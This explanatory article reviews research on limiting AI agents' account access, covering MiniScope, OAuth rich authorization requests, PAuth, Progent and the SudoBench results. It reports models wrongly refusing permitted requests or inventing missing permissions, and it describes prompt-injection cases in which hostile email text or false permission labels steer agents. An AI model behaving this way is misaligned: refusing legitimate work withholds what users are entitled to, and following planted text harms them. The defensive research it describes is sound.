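MiniScope is a research system that sits between an AI agent and its user's accounts. It works out which scopes a task requires, prompts the user to approve them, and blocks any tool call they don't cover. Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and IBM Research used part of it for their audit of ChatGPT and Claude connectors, but designed it to run while an agent works. It is fast, and its checks don't rely on a language model. Its main weakness is that it measures a scope by how many kinds of operation it permits, regardless of how many files or calendars it covers. By that measure, permission to read every file in a Google Drive counts as less access than permission to edit one chosen file.

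### From a request to a checked tool call

An agent starts with no permissions in MiniScope. In the example task, it would get them like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to read this week's mail, find a free hour and draft a reply.
2. The agent writes a plan, which lists the tool calls it expects to make and shows which calls need the results of earlier ones.
3. MiniScope separates the Gmail calls from the Calendar calls and finds the smallest set of scopes for each service, taking into account any that the user has already approved.
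4. If the plan requires new scopes, MiniScope shows the user a short description of each one and asks for approval.
5. The agent receives a session token, which identifies its current conversation with the user and works only with MiniScope.
6. The agent attaches this token to each tool call. MiniScope intercepts the call and checks it against the approved scopes.
7. If the scopes cover the call, MiniScope adds the user's real credentials and forwards it to Gmail or Calendar. Otherwise the agent gets an error, and the call never reaches the service.

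MiniScope keeps the real credentials away from the agent to keep it from bypassing the check in step 6. An agent that held them could submit a harmless plan, wait for approval and then send Gmail a different request.

The provider doesn't enforce MiniScope's limits, just as it doesn't enforce limits set in a connector. Google receives a request with the user's real credentials, which may permit much more than the user approved in MiniScope. An agent could therefore bypass MiniScope's check through a bug or a signed-in browser. Zhu and colleagues leave browser agents to future work.

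MiniScope defines a system as secure if, at every step *j*, the permissions that the user has approved so far (*ρⱼ*) allow every call that the services carry out (*cⱼ*). This must hold even if an attacker chooses the language model and plants hostile text in the user's mail. The definition doesn't require the calls to be the ones the user wanted.

### Building a hierarchy of scopes

To find the smallest set of scopes, MiniScope needs to know which scopes permit which API methods. Providers publish this information for developers, and MiniScope arranges it in a hierarchy. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of methods that scope *s* permits. Scope *t* belongs above *s* if it permits everything that *s* does and more:

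*M*(*s*) ⊂ *M*(*t*).

If several scopes meet this condition, the one with the fewest methods goes directly above *s*.

The table applies this rule to the list Google published for Drive in April 2026, which has 58 methods and ten scopes. It shows seven of the ten scopes.

| Scope | Methods permitted | Directly above it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `drive` | 57 | Nothing | Every file |
| `drive.file` | 43 | `drive` | Files the user has opened with the app, or that the app created |
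| `drive.readonly` | 29 | `drive` | Every file, without changes |
| `drive.metadata` | 20 | `drive.file` | Names and other details of every file |
| `drive.meet.readonly` | 18 | `drive.readonly` | Files from Google Meet |
| `drive.photos.readonly` | 13 | `drive.file` | Google Photos |
| `drive.scripts` | 1 | `drive.metadata` and `drive.appdata` | Apps Script programs |

Other services have different hierarchies. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a single tree with five levels. Slack has 84 scopes, but few are related, and Dropbox's 13 scopes have no levels. Choosing scopes is easy in a service like Dropbox, where each method belongs to only one scope.

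The hierarchy's accuracy depends on the documentation behind it. Zhu and colleagues report that Outlook's `Mail.Read` does not fall below `Mail.ReadWrite`, although Microsoft says `Mail.ReadWrite` includes the ability to read all mail. This may be because a few of Microsoft's pages mention only `Mail.Read`. If so, MiniScope could request both permissions when `Mail.ReadWrite` would be enough.

### Finding the cheapest sufficient set

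A simpler approach is to choose, for each call, the scope that permits the fewest methods, and then combine the results. This works if the scopes that permit a call always form a single line from narrow to broad. In Google Calendar, however, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one route through the hierarchy. For example, Google's *Calendars* reference page lists five scopes for the method that returns a calendar's basic details, any of which is enough.

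Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. They solve it separately for each service.

- *V* is the set of the service's scopes, and *v* is any one of them.
- *e₁*, …, *eₙ* are the calls in the agent's plan.
- *Sᵢ* is the set of scopes that the documentation lists for call *eᵢ*.
- *x*(*v*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v*, and 0 if it doesn't.
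- *c*(*v*) is the cost of scope *v*, which is the number of methods it permits.
- subtree(*v*) is *v* together with every scope below it in the hierarchy.

MiniScope chooses the values of *x*(*v*) that minimise the total cost,

Σ *c*(*v*) · *x*(*v*), summed over every *v* in *V*,

on the condition that, for each call *eᵢ*,

Σ *x*(*v*) ≥ 1, summed over every *v* whose subtree contains a scope in *Sᵢ*.

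For each call, the condition requires MiniScope to select at least one scope that permits the call, either directly or because it sits above a scope that does.

Suppose an agent plans to download a document from Drive and add a comment to it. According to Google, three scopes permit the download: `drive`, `drive.file` and `drive.readonly`. Only `drive` and `drive.file` permit the comment. The other scopes permit neither call, so the problem is to minimise

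57 · *x*(`drive`) + 43 · *x*(`drive.file`) + 29 · *x*(`drive.readonly`)

on two conditions:

- Download: *x*(`drive`) + *x*(`drive.file`) + *x*(`drive.readonly`) ≥ 1
- Comment: *x*(`drive`) + *x*(`drive.file`) ≥ 1

There are few enough combinations to check by hand.

| Scopes selected | Cost | Enough for both calls? |
|---|---|---|
| `drive.readonly` | 29 | No, it doesn't permit comments |
| `drive.file` | 43 | Yes |
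| `drive` | 57 | Yes |
| `drive.readonly` and `drive.file` | 29 + 43 = 72 | Yes |

Any other combination includes `drive` and at least one more scope, so its total is higher than that of `drive` alone. The answer is `drive.file`, with a total of 43. The simpler approach would choose `drive.readonly` for the download and `drive.file` for the comment, which would give the agent unnecessary read access to the whole Drive.

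The total of 72 counts some methods twice, because the two scopes share 25 methods and together permit only 47 different ones. The double counting doesn't change MiniScope's choice here, but it could in other cases. Suppose two narrow scopes permit 30 methods each and share 25, while one broad scope permits 50. The narrow pair permits only 35 different methods, but MiniScope would count 60 and choose the broad scope.

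Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how often the simpler approach fails. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested a similar approach on 23,448 synthetic workflows, each within one Google API. Taking the narrowest option at every step led to the smallest overall grant in 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of the workflows. The integer programme therefore seems to make little difference for most tasks in Google's services, but it runs so quickly that there is no real reason to leave it out.

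MiniScope's advantage also depends on having the whole plan at the start. If the agent first plans only to download the document, MiniScope requests `drive.readonly`. If the agent then reads the document and decides to comment, MiniScope keeps the approved scope and requests the smallest addition, `drive.file`. The agent ends up with the same two scopes the simpler approach would have chosen. Many agents plan in stages like this because they can't know what to do with a document until they have read it.

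### Methods are a poor measure of reach

For the download alone, MiniScope selects `drive.readonly` because it permits 29 methods, while `drive.file` permits 43. The agent therefore gets permission to read every file in the Drive just to download one document. `drive.file` would have limited the agent to chosen files, but it permits more methods because it also allows changes to those files.

Choosing between `drive.file` and `drive.readonly` means trading one risk for another, but the method count doesn't measure that trade-off. The count is 43 for `drive.file` whether the user has picked one file or a thousand, and 29 for `drive.readonly` even if the Drive contains ten years of tax returns.

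The same measure gives stranger results for other tasks. Zhu and colleagues don't report the following cases, which come from applying their rule to the list from Google:

- **Renaming a document** uses a method that five scopes permit. The cheapest is `drive.scripts`, because it permits nothing else. It covers Apps Script programs, so it probably wouldn't let the agent rename an ordinary document.
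- **Searching for last year's lease** uses the method that lists files. The cheapest scope for it is `drive.photos.readonly`, which covers Google Photos and presumably won't find a lease.

MiniScope can therefore request too little access as well as too much. A published list shows which methods a scope permits, but not which files those methods will work on. An attentive user might question a request for permission to modify scripts when the task is to rename a document.

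In Google Calendar, `calendar.events.owned` is safer than `calendar.events` because it leaves out other people's calendars. But Zhu and colleagues place it higher in the hierarchy because it permits more methods, so MiniScope would choose the riskier `calendar.events` for an ordinary change to an event. They also merge the scope for reading public events with the scope for reading events on the user's own calendars because both permit the same methods, although most people would consider a public holiday calendar much less private than their own appointments.

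According to the MiniScope paper, developers can replace its measure of cost with another. One option would be to multiply the number of methods by the number of files a scope covers. If a user has 5,000 files and has picked three, `drive.readonly` would cost 29 × 5,000 = 145,000, and `drive.file` would cost 43 × 3 = 129. MiniScope would then choose `drive.file` for the download. It would still need a way to tell whether the required document was among the three, because changing the cost measure doesn't change the test of whether a scope is sufficient.

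Even with a better measure, there isn't always a single smallest grant. Sometimes two grants are sufficient, each permits something the other doesn't, and no available grant is narrower than either. Xu found this in about 30 per cent of tasks built from Microsoft's permission lists and 3.2 per cent of those built from Google's. For example, two Google scopes allow an agent to read project details in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One permits 286 methods, including 144 that change something, and the other permits 565, including 61 that change something. MiniScope would choose the first because it permits fewer methods, but someone worried about accidental changes might well prefer the second.

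Xu suggests showing such alternatives to the person who approves the grant. This is reasonable for an administrator setting up an agent for a whole company, but someone who just wants a reply drafted may find a choice between two technical descriptions more of a burden than a help.

### Four answers to a permission request

MiniScope borrows its approval choices from mobile phones. When an agent needs a new scope, the user can choose one of four answers:

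- **Always allow** approves the scope for this session and all future ones.
- **Allow this session** approves it until the current conversation with the agent ends.
- **Allow once** approves it for the current operation only.
- **Don't allow** refuses it.

"Allow this session" adds a time limit that ordinary OAuth scopes lack, because MiniScope discards the permission automatically when the session ends.

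Zhu and colleagues show how the prompts could stop an agent from deleting the film-night email, which tells its recipient to delete it after replying. The user asks the agent to answer an email about an event. The agent first plans to find and read the message, so MiniScope requests read-only access. After reading it, the agent adds calls to send a reply and delete the original. Deletion requires a broader scope, so MiniScope asks for full access to Gmail, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

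In the paper's example, MiniScope combines sending and deleting in one request. The user refuses and the task stops, so the reply the user wanted doesn't go out either. But a user in a hurry could easily approve the request, since sending a reply does require more access than reading.

If a user chose "Always allow" for full Gmail access during an earlier task, MiniScope would let a later deletion through without a prompt. MiniScope checks every call, but permissions granted this way build up unless the user removes them. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on access that agents keep after using it, describes authorisation at one point and least privilege over a permission's whole life as "different properties".

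MiniScope also doesn't prevent mistakes within an approved scope. If a user lets an agent use `gmail.modify` to label messages, MiniScope will not stop the agent from trashing them. The prompts describe scopes, not the arguments of individual calls, so the user can approve "send messages" without seeing that a reply is going to the wrong person.

### The comparison with five language models

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten applications: Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Storage, Outlook, Outlook Calendar, Slack, Dropbox, Notion and Zoom. They had no public collection of real requests, so they used a language model to invent some. The simplest requests needed one method, others needed several methods in one application, and the most complex used several applications together, such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

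The researchers then gave five language models the same plans and permission lists and asked each for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. The three proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer for 70 to 83 per cent of requests, and the two open-weight models did so for 20 to 34 per cent.

The table shows the average over-privilege ratio, which is the number of methods the model's choice permits divided by the number MiniScope's choice permits. A ratio of 1.12 means the model's choice permits 12 per cent more methods.

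| Model | One method | Several methods, one application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

The scopes MiniScope chose permitted about 30 methods on average, so GPT-5's excess was usually small. Some models also chose scopes that were insufficient for the task, especially in Outlook.

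The comparison favours MiniScope because it uses MiniScope's own answers as the smallest set. A model that chose `drive.file` to download one document would get a ratio of 43 ÷ 29 = 1.48 and count as over-privileged, although many users would prefer its choice. The models disagreed with MiniScope most often in services with deep hierarchies, such as Google Calendar and Drive, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the hierarchies' complexity. But Calendar and Drive also have scopes that cover only certain calendars or files, so some of the supposed errors may have been sensible choices.

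All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones. Xu gave six frontier models the related but easier task of picking the grant with the least extra access from a list of grants that were all sufficient for a Microsoft task. The models avoided grants that were larger than necessary in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions, and picked the grant with the fewest operations in 74.1 per cent. This suggests that current models rarely choose an obviously excessive grant from a list, but they might do worse if they had to assemble a set of scopes themselves, as in MiniScope's test.

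Ordinary code still has advantages over a model that is nearly always right. It gives the same answer every time, and hostile text in an email can't change its rules. It is also cheap. Zhu and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5 choose the scopes for a request across several applications would cost an extra $0.063, while MiniScope can run on the user's computer.

According to the MiniScope paper's summary, the method adds 1 to 6 per cent to the time an agent takes. For requests across several applications, the average rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, which is slightly more than 6 per cent but hardly noticeable. When GPT-5 chose the scopes, the average was 20.5 seconds. These figures exclude the time users take to answer prompts, which would probably be the longest delay.

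*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends also measuring false denials, where a system blocks something the user wanted. Zhu and colleagues expect MiniScope not to interfere with harmless tasks but give no rate of false denials. The search for a lease, for example, might fail if the agent received only the least permissive scope.

### Simulated users and approval fatigue

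To estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt people, Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate about 500 Gmail requests, meant to represent three months of use. They then simulated four users:

- One always chose "Always allow".
- One always chose "Allow once".
- One chose "Always allow" for read-only scopes and "Allow once" for the rest.
- A language model played the fourth, with instructions to consider security.

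They report that between 18 and 60 per cent of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user. With 500 requests in three months, that is roughly one to three prompts a day. The range evidently excludes the user who always chose "Always allow" and saw only a few prompts at the start. The user played by a language model needed a quarter as many confirmations as with a system that asks about each method separately.

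One or two prompts a day seems tolerable, though no real users took part. The simulation also didn't test whether people would catch a mistake, because the language model playing the four users could give permanent or one-time approval but never refuse.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve overly broad requests or overlook subtle risks. They consider some interruption necessary for security, but suggest two ways to reduce it. Software could predict what a user would approve, although they warn that such predictions are still unreliable. Developers could also group methods differently in the hierarchy, which changes how often prompts appear.

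MiniScope uses fairly coarse permissions to avoid approval fatigue. It could check individual methods, or limit a Slack message to one channel by examining the call's arguments, but users who had to approve every such detail might stop reading the requests. The paper leaves finer permissions as an optional extension, which might later adapt to the sensitivity of the data and the user's experience.

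This is a good argument against asking more questions, but finer limits don't always require that. Because MiniScope checks every call itself, it could allow the method that saves a draft and block the methods that send mail, even though `gmail.compose` permits all of them. The user would approve drafting once, as before, and the assistant couldn't send anything through MiniScope.

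## Permissions limited to one task: PAuth and SudoBench

A scope for sending mail lets an agent send any number of messages, to anyone, about anything. MiniScope can pick a narrower scope, but it doesn't normally check a call's arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Two other research systems, PAuth and Progent, do check them, so a user could let an agent send one reply to one person and nothing else. Both stopped nearly all the unwanted calls in their tests. SudoBench tests a weaker arrangement, in which the prompt lists what the model may do but no software enforces the list. Even with the list, ten models carried out about one in six of the requests they should have refused.

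### Stating the details in an OAuth request

Suppose a user wants an assistant to send Ana one reply in an existing thread before noon. No Gmail scope can restrict sending by recipient, thread, number of messages or deadline.

OAuth has a standard way to state such details, the Rich Authorization Requests extension, defined in *RFC 9396* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell. It adds the `authorization_details` parameter, which an application can send alongside scopes or instead of them. The parameter contains a list of objects, each with a type and the fields that type allows. The main example in the RFC is a bank transfer, with fields for the amount, the currency and the payee's account.

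The provider decides which types exist. If Google defined one for replies, a request for the message to Ana might look like this (the type and several of the fields are invented):

```
[{
  "type": "mail_reply",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "thread-4821",
  "recipients": ["ana@example.com"],
  "max_messages": 1,
  "expires": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z"
}]
```

The consent screen would show these details, the provider would attach them to the access token, and the mail service would compare each call with them. The service would reject a second message to Ana or any message to Ben.

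An object grants every combination of the values it lists. If it lists two actions, "read" and "send", and two threads, the agent can read and send in both threads. To let the agent read one thread and reply only in the other, the connector has to send two objects.

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to accept such requests for mail. In *Dynamic scope / claims for OAuth2 / OIDC flows using EntraID*, Thakker (2024) asked on Microsoft's forum whether an application could get a user's consent to rename a specific file. A moderator replied that Entra does not support the extension. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, written after May 2026, still describes Entra as "scope-centric". Google's Gmail documentation lists scopes, and Google doesn't seem to have said whether it plans to support anything finer.

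A connector can't get round this by adding its own "recipients" field, because a provider that follows the standard must refuse any type or field it doesn't recognise. Connectors also have no standard way to look up which fields a type has, though a draft by Zehavi (2026), *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes one.

Banks are further ahead. Ping Identity's *OAuth rich authorization requests* documents support for these requests in the company's identity server and mentions open banking as a use. Payments suit the format because each has only a few important details and customers are used to approving them one at a time.

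### How PAuth turns a task into a permission

Finer scopes alone wouldn't solve the problem. A provider that wanted a separate scope for every possible group of recipients among 20 colleagues would need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 scopes. A rich authorization request avoids this by listing the recipients by name, but those names must be known when the user approves it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that the user would then end up approving every call, as with confirmation prompts.

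They propose PAuth, which treats the user's request as the permission. Each service works out from the wording which calls it should receive, and accepts only those. In their main example, a user wants to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles it like this:

1. The user checks the text of the task and signs it, so the agent can't change it. Citi and Chase both receive the signed text.
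2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. The model has no access to mail, web pages or other outside data, so hostile text there can't affect the translation.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines each call to that bank. Sharma and colleagues call this part a slice. Chase's slice permits a payment to the Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
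4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. The amount and the payee both match, so the payment goes through.

If the agent asks for $301, or names another payee, Chase asks the user whether to allow it.

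The difference from a scope is easy to write down. Let *f*(*x*) be a call to operation *f* with arguments *x*. A scope permits *f*(*x*) for every *x*. PAuth permits it only if

*x* = *s*(*r*),

where *r* stands for the signed results of earlier calls and *s* is the calculation that the task implies. The formula is fixed before the agent starts, but the values can come later.

This is useful in one of the banking tests, where the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend" without naming the friend. The slice searches the ten most recent transactions for an incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and permits a refund of that amount only to its sender, so the agent can't choose the recipient. However, the slice uses the first payment that matches. If two friends had each sent 10.00, PAuth wouldn't prompt the user to choose between them, and the bank might accept a refund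 to the wrong one.

PAuth is less convenient when a language model has to produce one of a call's arguments. No service can calculate in advance what the model will write, so PAuth asks the user to approve the call. This probably matters more for email than for payments, because people often want an assistant to write the message as well as send it. A service could check that a reply is going to Ana, but the user would presumably still have to approve it because the model wrote the text.

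### PAuth's results with original and rewritten tasks

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. Most of the tasks came from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, such as a payment of the wrong amount, a message to the wrong recipient or a purchase that skipped a budget check.

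| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without a prompt | Unwanted calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The other 29 original tasks were too vague or depended on the contents of a file or message. In one, the agent had to invite "our new colleague" to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The rewritten version included her name (Dora), her email address and two channels.

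The figure of 71 is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because people often ask an assistant for help when they don't have the details. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent could look up the details and add them to the task description. The user would then have to check the new text carefully, because that text would determine what the agent is permitted to do.

"Stopped" means that PAuth asked the user to approve the call, so a careless user could still approve a wrong one. But PAuth asks much less often than a system that requires approval for every call. Such a system would ask at least three times in 44 of the 100 tasks, and at least five times in 26.

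A mistake in the translation could also produce a wrong rule. Two authors read the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, and the four language models they tested produced correct programs for every task they were given. Sharma and colleagues expect most mistakes on harder tasks to block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule would have to match a wrong call exactly to let it through. That argument is reasonable for random errors but weaker for a misunderstanding that the agent and the service share, such as both taking "Maria" to be the same wrong person.

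The translation costs only $0.002 to $0.038 per task at each service. The larger obstacle is that every service has to run a model and receive the text of the task. If a user asks an assistant to tell Ana about a hospital appointment and then pay the rent, the bank also receives the part about the hospital. An organisation could instead run its own proxy, which would check the calls and hold ordinary OAuth tokens for Gmail or Outlook. Google and Microsoft wouldn't have to change anything, but their tokens would be as broad as before, and the user would depend on the proxy.

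PAuth also doesn't seem to limit how many times an agent can make a permitted call. The check compares the call's arguments with the rule, and Sharma and colleagues don't describe a way to count calls. An agent that thought its reply to Ana had failed might send it again, and a service would need an extra check to block the second copy.

### Progent's rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts rules between the agent and its tools, so the provider doesn't have to change anything. A rule can allow a call, as in "allow a Slack message if the recipient is `alice`", or forbid one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. People can write the rules by hand, or a language model can write them for each task and update them as the agent works.

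In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. At first, the only rule lets the agent search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes new rules for reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. These give the agent more access, so they need approval.
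3. The agent finds that the user's name on Slack is `alice`. The model restricts Slack messages to that recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes access.
4. One of the recent emails contains hostile text telling the agent to forward the whole inbox. No rule allows this, and a new one would need approval.

Progent doesn't rely on the language model to say whether a change gives the agent more access. It uses a solver, a program that can settle questions of logic. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P′*) the set under the new ones, Progent applies the change automatically only if

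*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Such a change can't make the worst case worse, according to the rule for smaller grants given earlier. Only 6 per cent of the updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

Progent cut the attackers' success rate in those tests from 39.9 per cent with no defence to 1.0 per cent, even though the simulated user approved every request for more access. When the model wrote rules at the start and never updated them, the rate was 2.5 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the first set of rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

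These tests covered attacks but not accidents. Progent would block a mistaken call as well as a malicious one if the rules were right. But the model can narrow a rule to the wrong value. If an agent looks up the wrong Alice, the model may restrict messages to her, and Progent will apply that change without requiring approval. Switching to the right Alice would then count as new access and need approval.

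Progent can enforce rules that people write in advance, and it can also generate rules from the user's task. Sharma and colleagues describe only the hand-written rules, which makes Progent seem less similar to PAuth than it is. The main difference is that Progent's model may change the rules after the agent has read new material, while PAuth fixes the formula at the start.

### What models do with a list of permissions

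A much simpler approach is to list the agent's permissions in its prompt and tell it to refuse everything else. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works.

SudoBench has 135 pairs of scenarios, set in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one fact about who is asking or what they are allowed to do. The model should carry out the request in one scenario and refuse it in the other. It passes a pair only if it gets both right, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

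The pairs form three equal groups:

- A verified user asks for something that their permissions either do or don't cover.
- A document asks the agent to do something, and its author is either a verified colleague or an unverified person.
- A verified colleague's document asks for something that the listed permissions either do or don't cover.

Siu and colleagues ran the scenarios under four conditions. With "None", the model received no information about authors or permissions. With "Source", a label above each document showed its author and whether the system had verified them. With "Scopes", the prompt listed the permitted actions and told the model to refuse any others. "Full" combined the labels with the list.

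The ten models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7, MiMo v2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The tests took place in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

The table gives averages for all ten. The two middle columns add together results that Siu and colleagues report separately.

| Condition | Forbidden requests carried out | Permitted requests not completed | Pairs with both right |
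|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| Source | 45.5% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| Scopes | 16.7% | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Full | 14.5% | 37.1% | 49.3% |
| Full, with an enforced check | 0% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

Listing the permissions in the prompt greatly changed how models handled forbidden requests but had almost no effect on how they handled permitted ones. Models failed to complete 37 to 39 per cent of permitted requests whatever the prompt contained.

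The rate of wrongful refusals is lower than 37 per cent, because not all of these failures were wrongful refusals, but it is still high enough to annoy people who use an assistant every day. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of the failures. In 22 per cent, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, although the user was allowed to use it. In another 12 per cent, the model said that a permission was missing when nothing in the prompt supported this. Runs that reached the limit of five turns accounted for 15 per cent of the failures under "Full".

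Results also varied widely between models. Under "Full", GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98 to 100 per cent of forbidden requests, but completed only 33 to 61 per cent of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of permitted requests and refused only 32 per cent of forbidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, with both answers right in 64.4 per cent of pairs.

### Obedience and enforcement

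SudoBench measures whether a model obeys a limit it has been told about. The models had the same eight tools in every scenario, including one for sending email, regardless of the permissions listed. The test software recorded their calls without carrying them out, but in a real mailbox with a broad token, the forbidden messages would have been sent.

The figure of 16.7 per cent therefore isn't an error rate for OAuth scopes, because the provider enforces those whatever the model does.

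Siu and colleagues calculated what would happen if software blocked every forbidden call (last row of the table). No forbidden requests get through, but the models still fail 37.1 per cent of the permitted ones, because a check can't make a model attempt a call. This is a best case, because when a document asks for the action, the software would have to identify which text led to the call, and ordinary permission checks don't record that.

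Text in a document can also mislead a model about its permissions. When the researchers put a false permission or a false author label into a document, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs.

Enforcement can prevent useful work too. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the person responsible for the data sets the maximum access, and the rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. They used simulated versions of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. Failures, such as protected data reaching the agent or a forbidden change going through, fell from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent of trials. The agents also fulfilled fewer tasks, down from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. Some of the lost work presumably depended on access that the agents shouldn't have had, because the share of tasks they completed both usefully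 and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

### Sending the minutes to everyone who attended

The difficulty with limiting recipients is clearest when nobody has named them. Suppose a user says, "Send the minutes to everyone who attended Tuesday's project meeting." The calendar shows that the user invited Ana, Ben, Dev and an outside consultant, Elena. Dev declined and the others accepted, so the minutes should go to Ana, Ben and Elena.

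A fixed list of colleagues, such as one enforced by an Exchange mail-flow rule, blocks Elena, who should receive the minutes, and wrongly permits Dev and everyone else at the company. Adding Elena to the list lets her receive these minutes, but she then stays on it for every later task.

A person could write a new rule for each task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes tests in which researchers specify the permitted actions and resources for each task, the service enforces those limits, and the model can't add permissions. This gives a person full control, but the user would have to look up the attendees before giving the agent permission to write to them, which is a good part of the job they wanted to hand over.

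**With rich authorization requests**, the connector could first request access to the calendar and then, after reading the event, request permission to send one message to the three addresses. The user would see the names and approve them, much as with an ordinary confirmation prompt, and the mail service would then enforce the list.

A provider could avoid the second request by defining a field for "people who accepted this event", since the standard lets each provider choose its own fields. The user would approve the condition once, and the provider would look up the names. Google and Microsoft could do this because each runs both the calendar and the mail service. The standard already allows a provider to fill in missing details, such as which bank accounts an application may see, while the user is giving consent (Lodderstedt et al.).

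**Progent** could begin with a rule that lets the agent email anyone, since the user has asked it to send something. After the agent reads the calendar, the model would restrict the rule to the three addresses without prompting the user. A more cautious first set of rules would not allow sending, and the user would have to approve it once the names were known. If the company also had a hand-written rule against emailing outsiders, Progent would block the message to Elena whatever the model proposed.

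**PAuth** would derive something like this from the task, with invented names for the tools:

```
let meeting = Calendar.getEvent("Project meeting, 1 December")
Mail.send(to = meeting.accepted, attachment = "Minutes.pdf")
```

The calendar returns the recipients in a signed envelope, and the mail service accepts only that list, so nobody has to write it out. If the agent wrote a covering note, the user would get a prompt, but could avoid this by including the note's wording in the task.

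This version works because the calendar returns the addresses as a single list. PAuth's translated programs can't contain loops, so if the mail tool accepted only one recipient at a time, the translator would have to write a separate step for each attendee before the number of attendees was known.

The missing names are easiest to handle with a list of permissions in the prompt, as in SudoBench, because the model can read the calendar, decide who attended and send the message. But the list would include permission to send mail, so even a model that never exceeded its permissions could write to the wrong people.

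Now suppose that the agent opens Wednesday's client meeting by mistake. The table shows what each approach would probably do.

| Approach | Who writes the rule | If the agent opens the wrong meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | An administrator or the user | The list blocks the clients, but still permits any colleague |
| Rich authorization request | The provider defines the fields, the connector fills them in and the user approves | The user can notice the clients' names |
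| Progent | A model, within any hand-written limits | The model may restrict the rule to the clients, and the message goes out |
| PAuth | A model at each service, from the user's signed text | The service asks the user, because the meeting doesn't match the task |
| List in the prompt | Whoever sets up the agent | The message goes out unless the model notices |

PAuth does best here because the user named the meeting. If the user had written only "the meeting", the service could not have determined which one they meant.

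All five approaches depend on the calendar, which records who accepted an invitation, not who attended. If Ben accepted but was ill on Tuesday, he still gets the minutes. This is usually harmless, but less so if the others discussed his performance. The user can avoid this by naming the recipients, though that takes longer for large meetings.

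## How long access lasts: the Drift token theft and the Instinct assistant

Ending an agent's access sooner helps against theft and permissions people forget to revoke, but it does little about the agent's own mistakes, which can be over in minutes. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from a website chatbot called Drift to copy company data for at least ten days. Access that expired sooner might have limited the theft. A year later, an assistant called Instinct summarised a user's email three hours after she had disconnected it. Earlier expiry would not have helped her, because the assistant was working from copies it had already made.

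### Why an hourly token can last for months

Google's access tokens last one hour, so an old token that somebody finds in a log file has probably expired. The short lifetime also limits how long a revoked token can keep working, because some services check tokens without contacting the system that issued them and may accept a revoked token until it expires.

An agent with a refresh token can keep working after its one-hour access token expires, without the user signing in again. Google's instructions for agent developers say that the agent's software gets a refresh token by adding `access_type=offline` to its authorisation request. If the user has already approved the agent, the software also adds `prompt=consent` to get a new refresh token. Some software can't add these settings, so its users have to sign in whenever the access token expires.

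Hourly sign-ins are a nuisance during the day and rule out most overnight work. Suppose an agent sorts mail from 11 pm to 7 am. With only the access token it received at 11 pm, it would stop at midnight, and the user would have to sign in seven more times before morning. A refresh token lets it work all night, but the company that runs the agent then has to store a credential that still works on later nights, whether or not the user wants more mail sorted.

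A refresh token that expired at 7 am would be a reasonable compromise. A thief who copied it at 3 am could use it for four hours, and the user would approve the agent once each evening. The provider would have to support expiry dates, or the company would have to delete the token itself. Deletion is the weaker safeguard because a stolen copy would still work.

### How much an agent can delete in an hour

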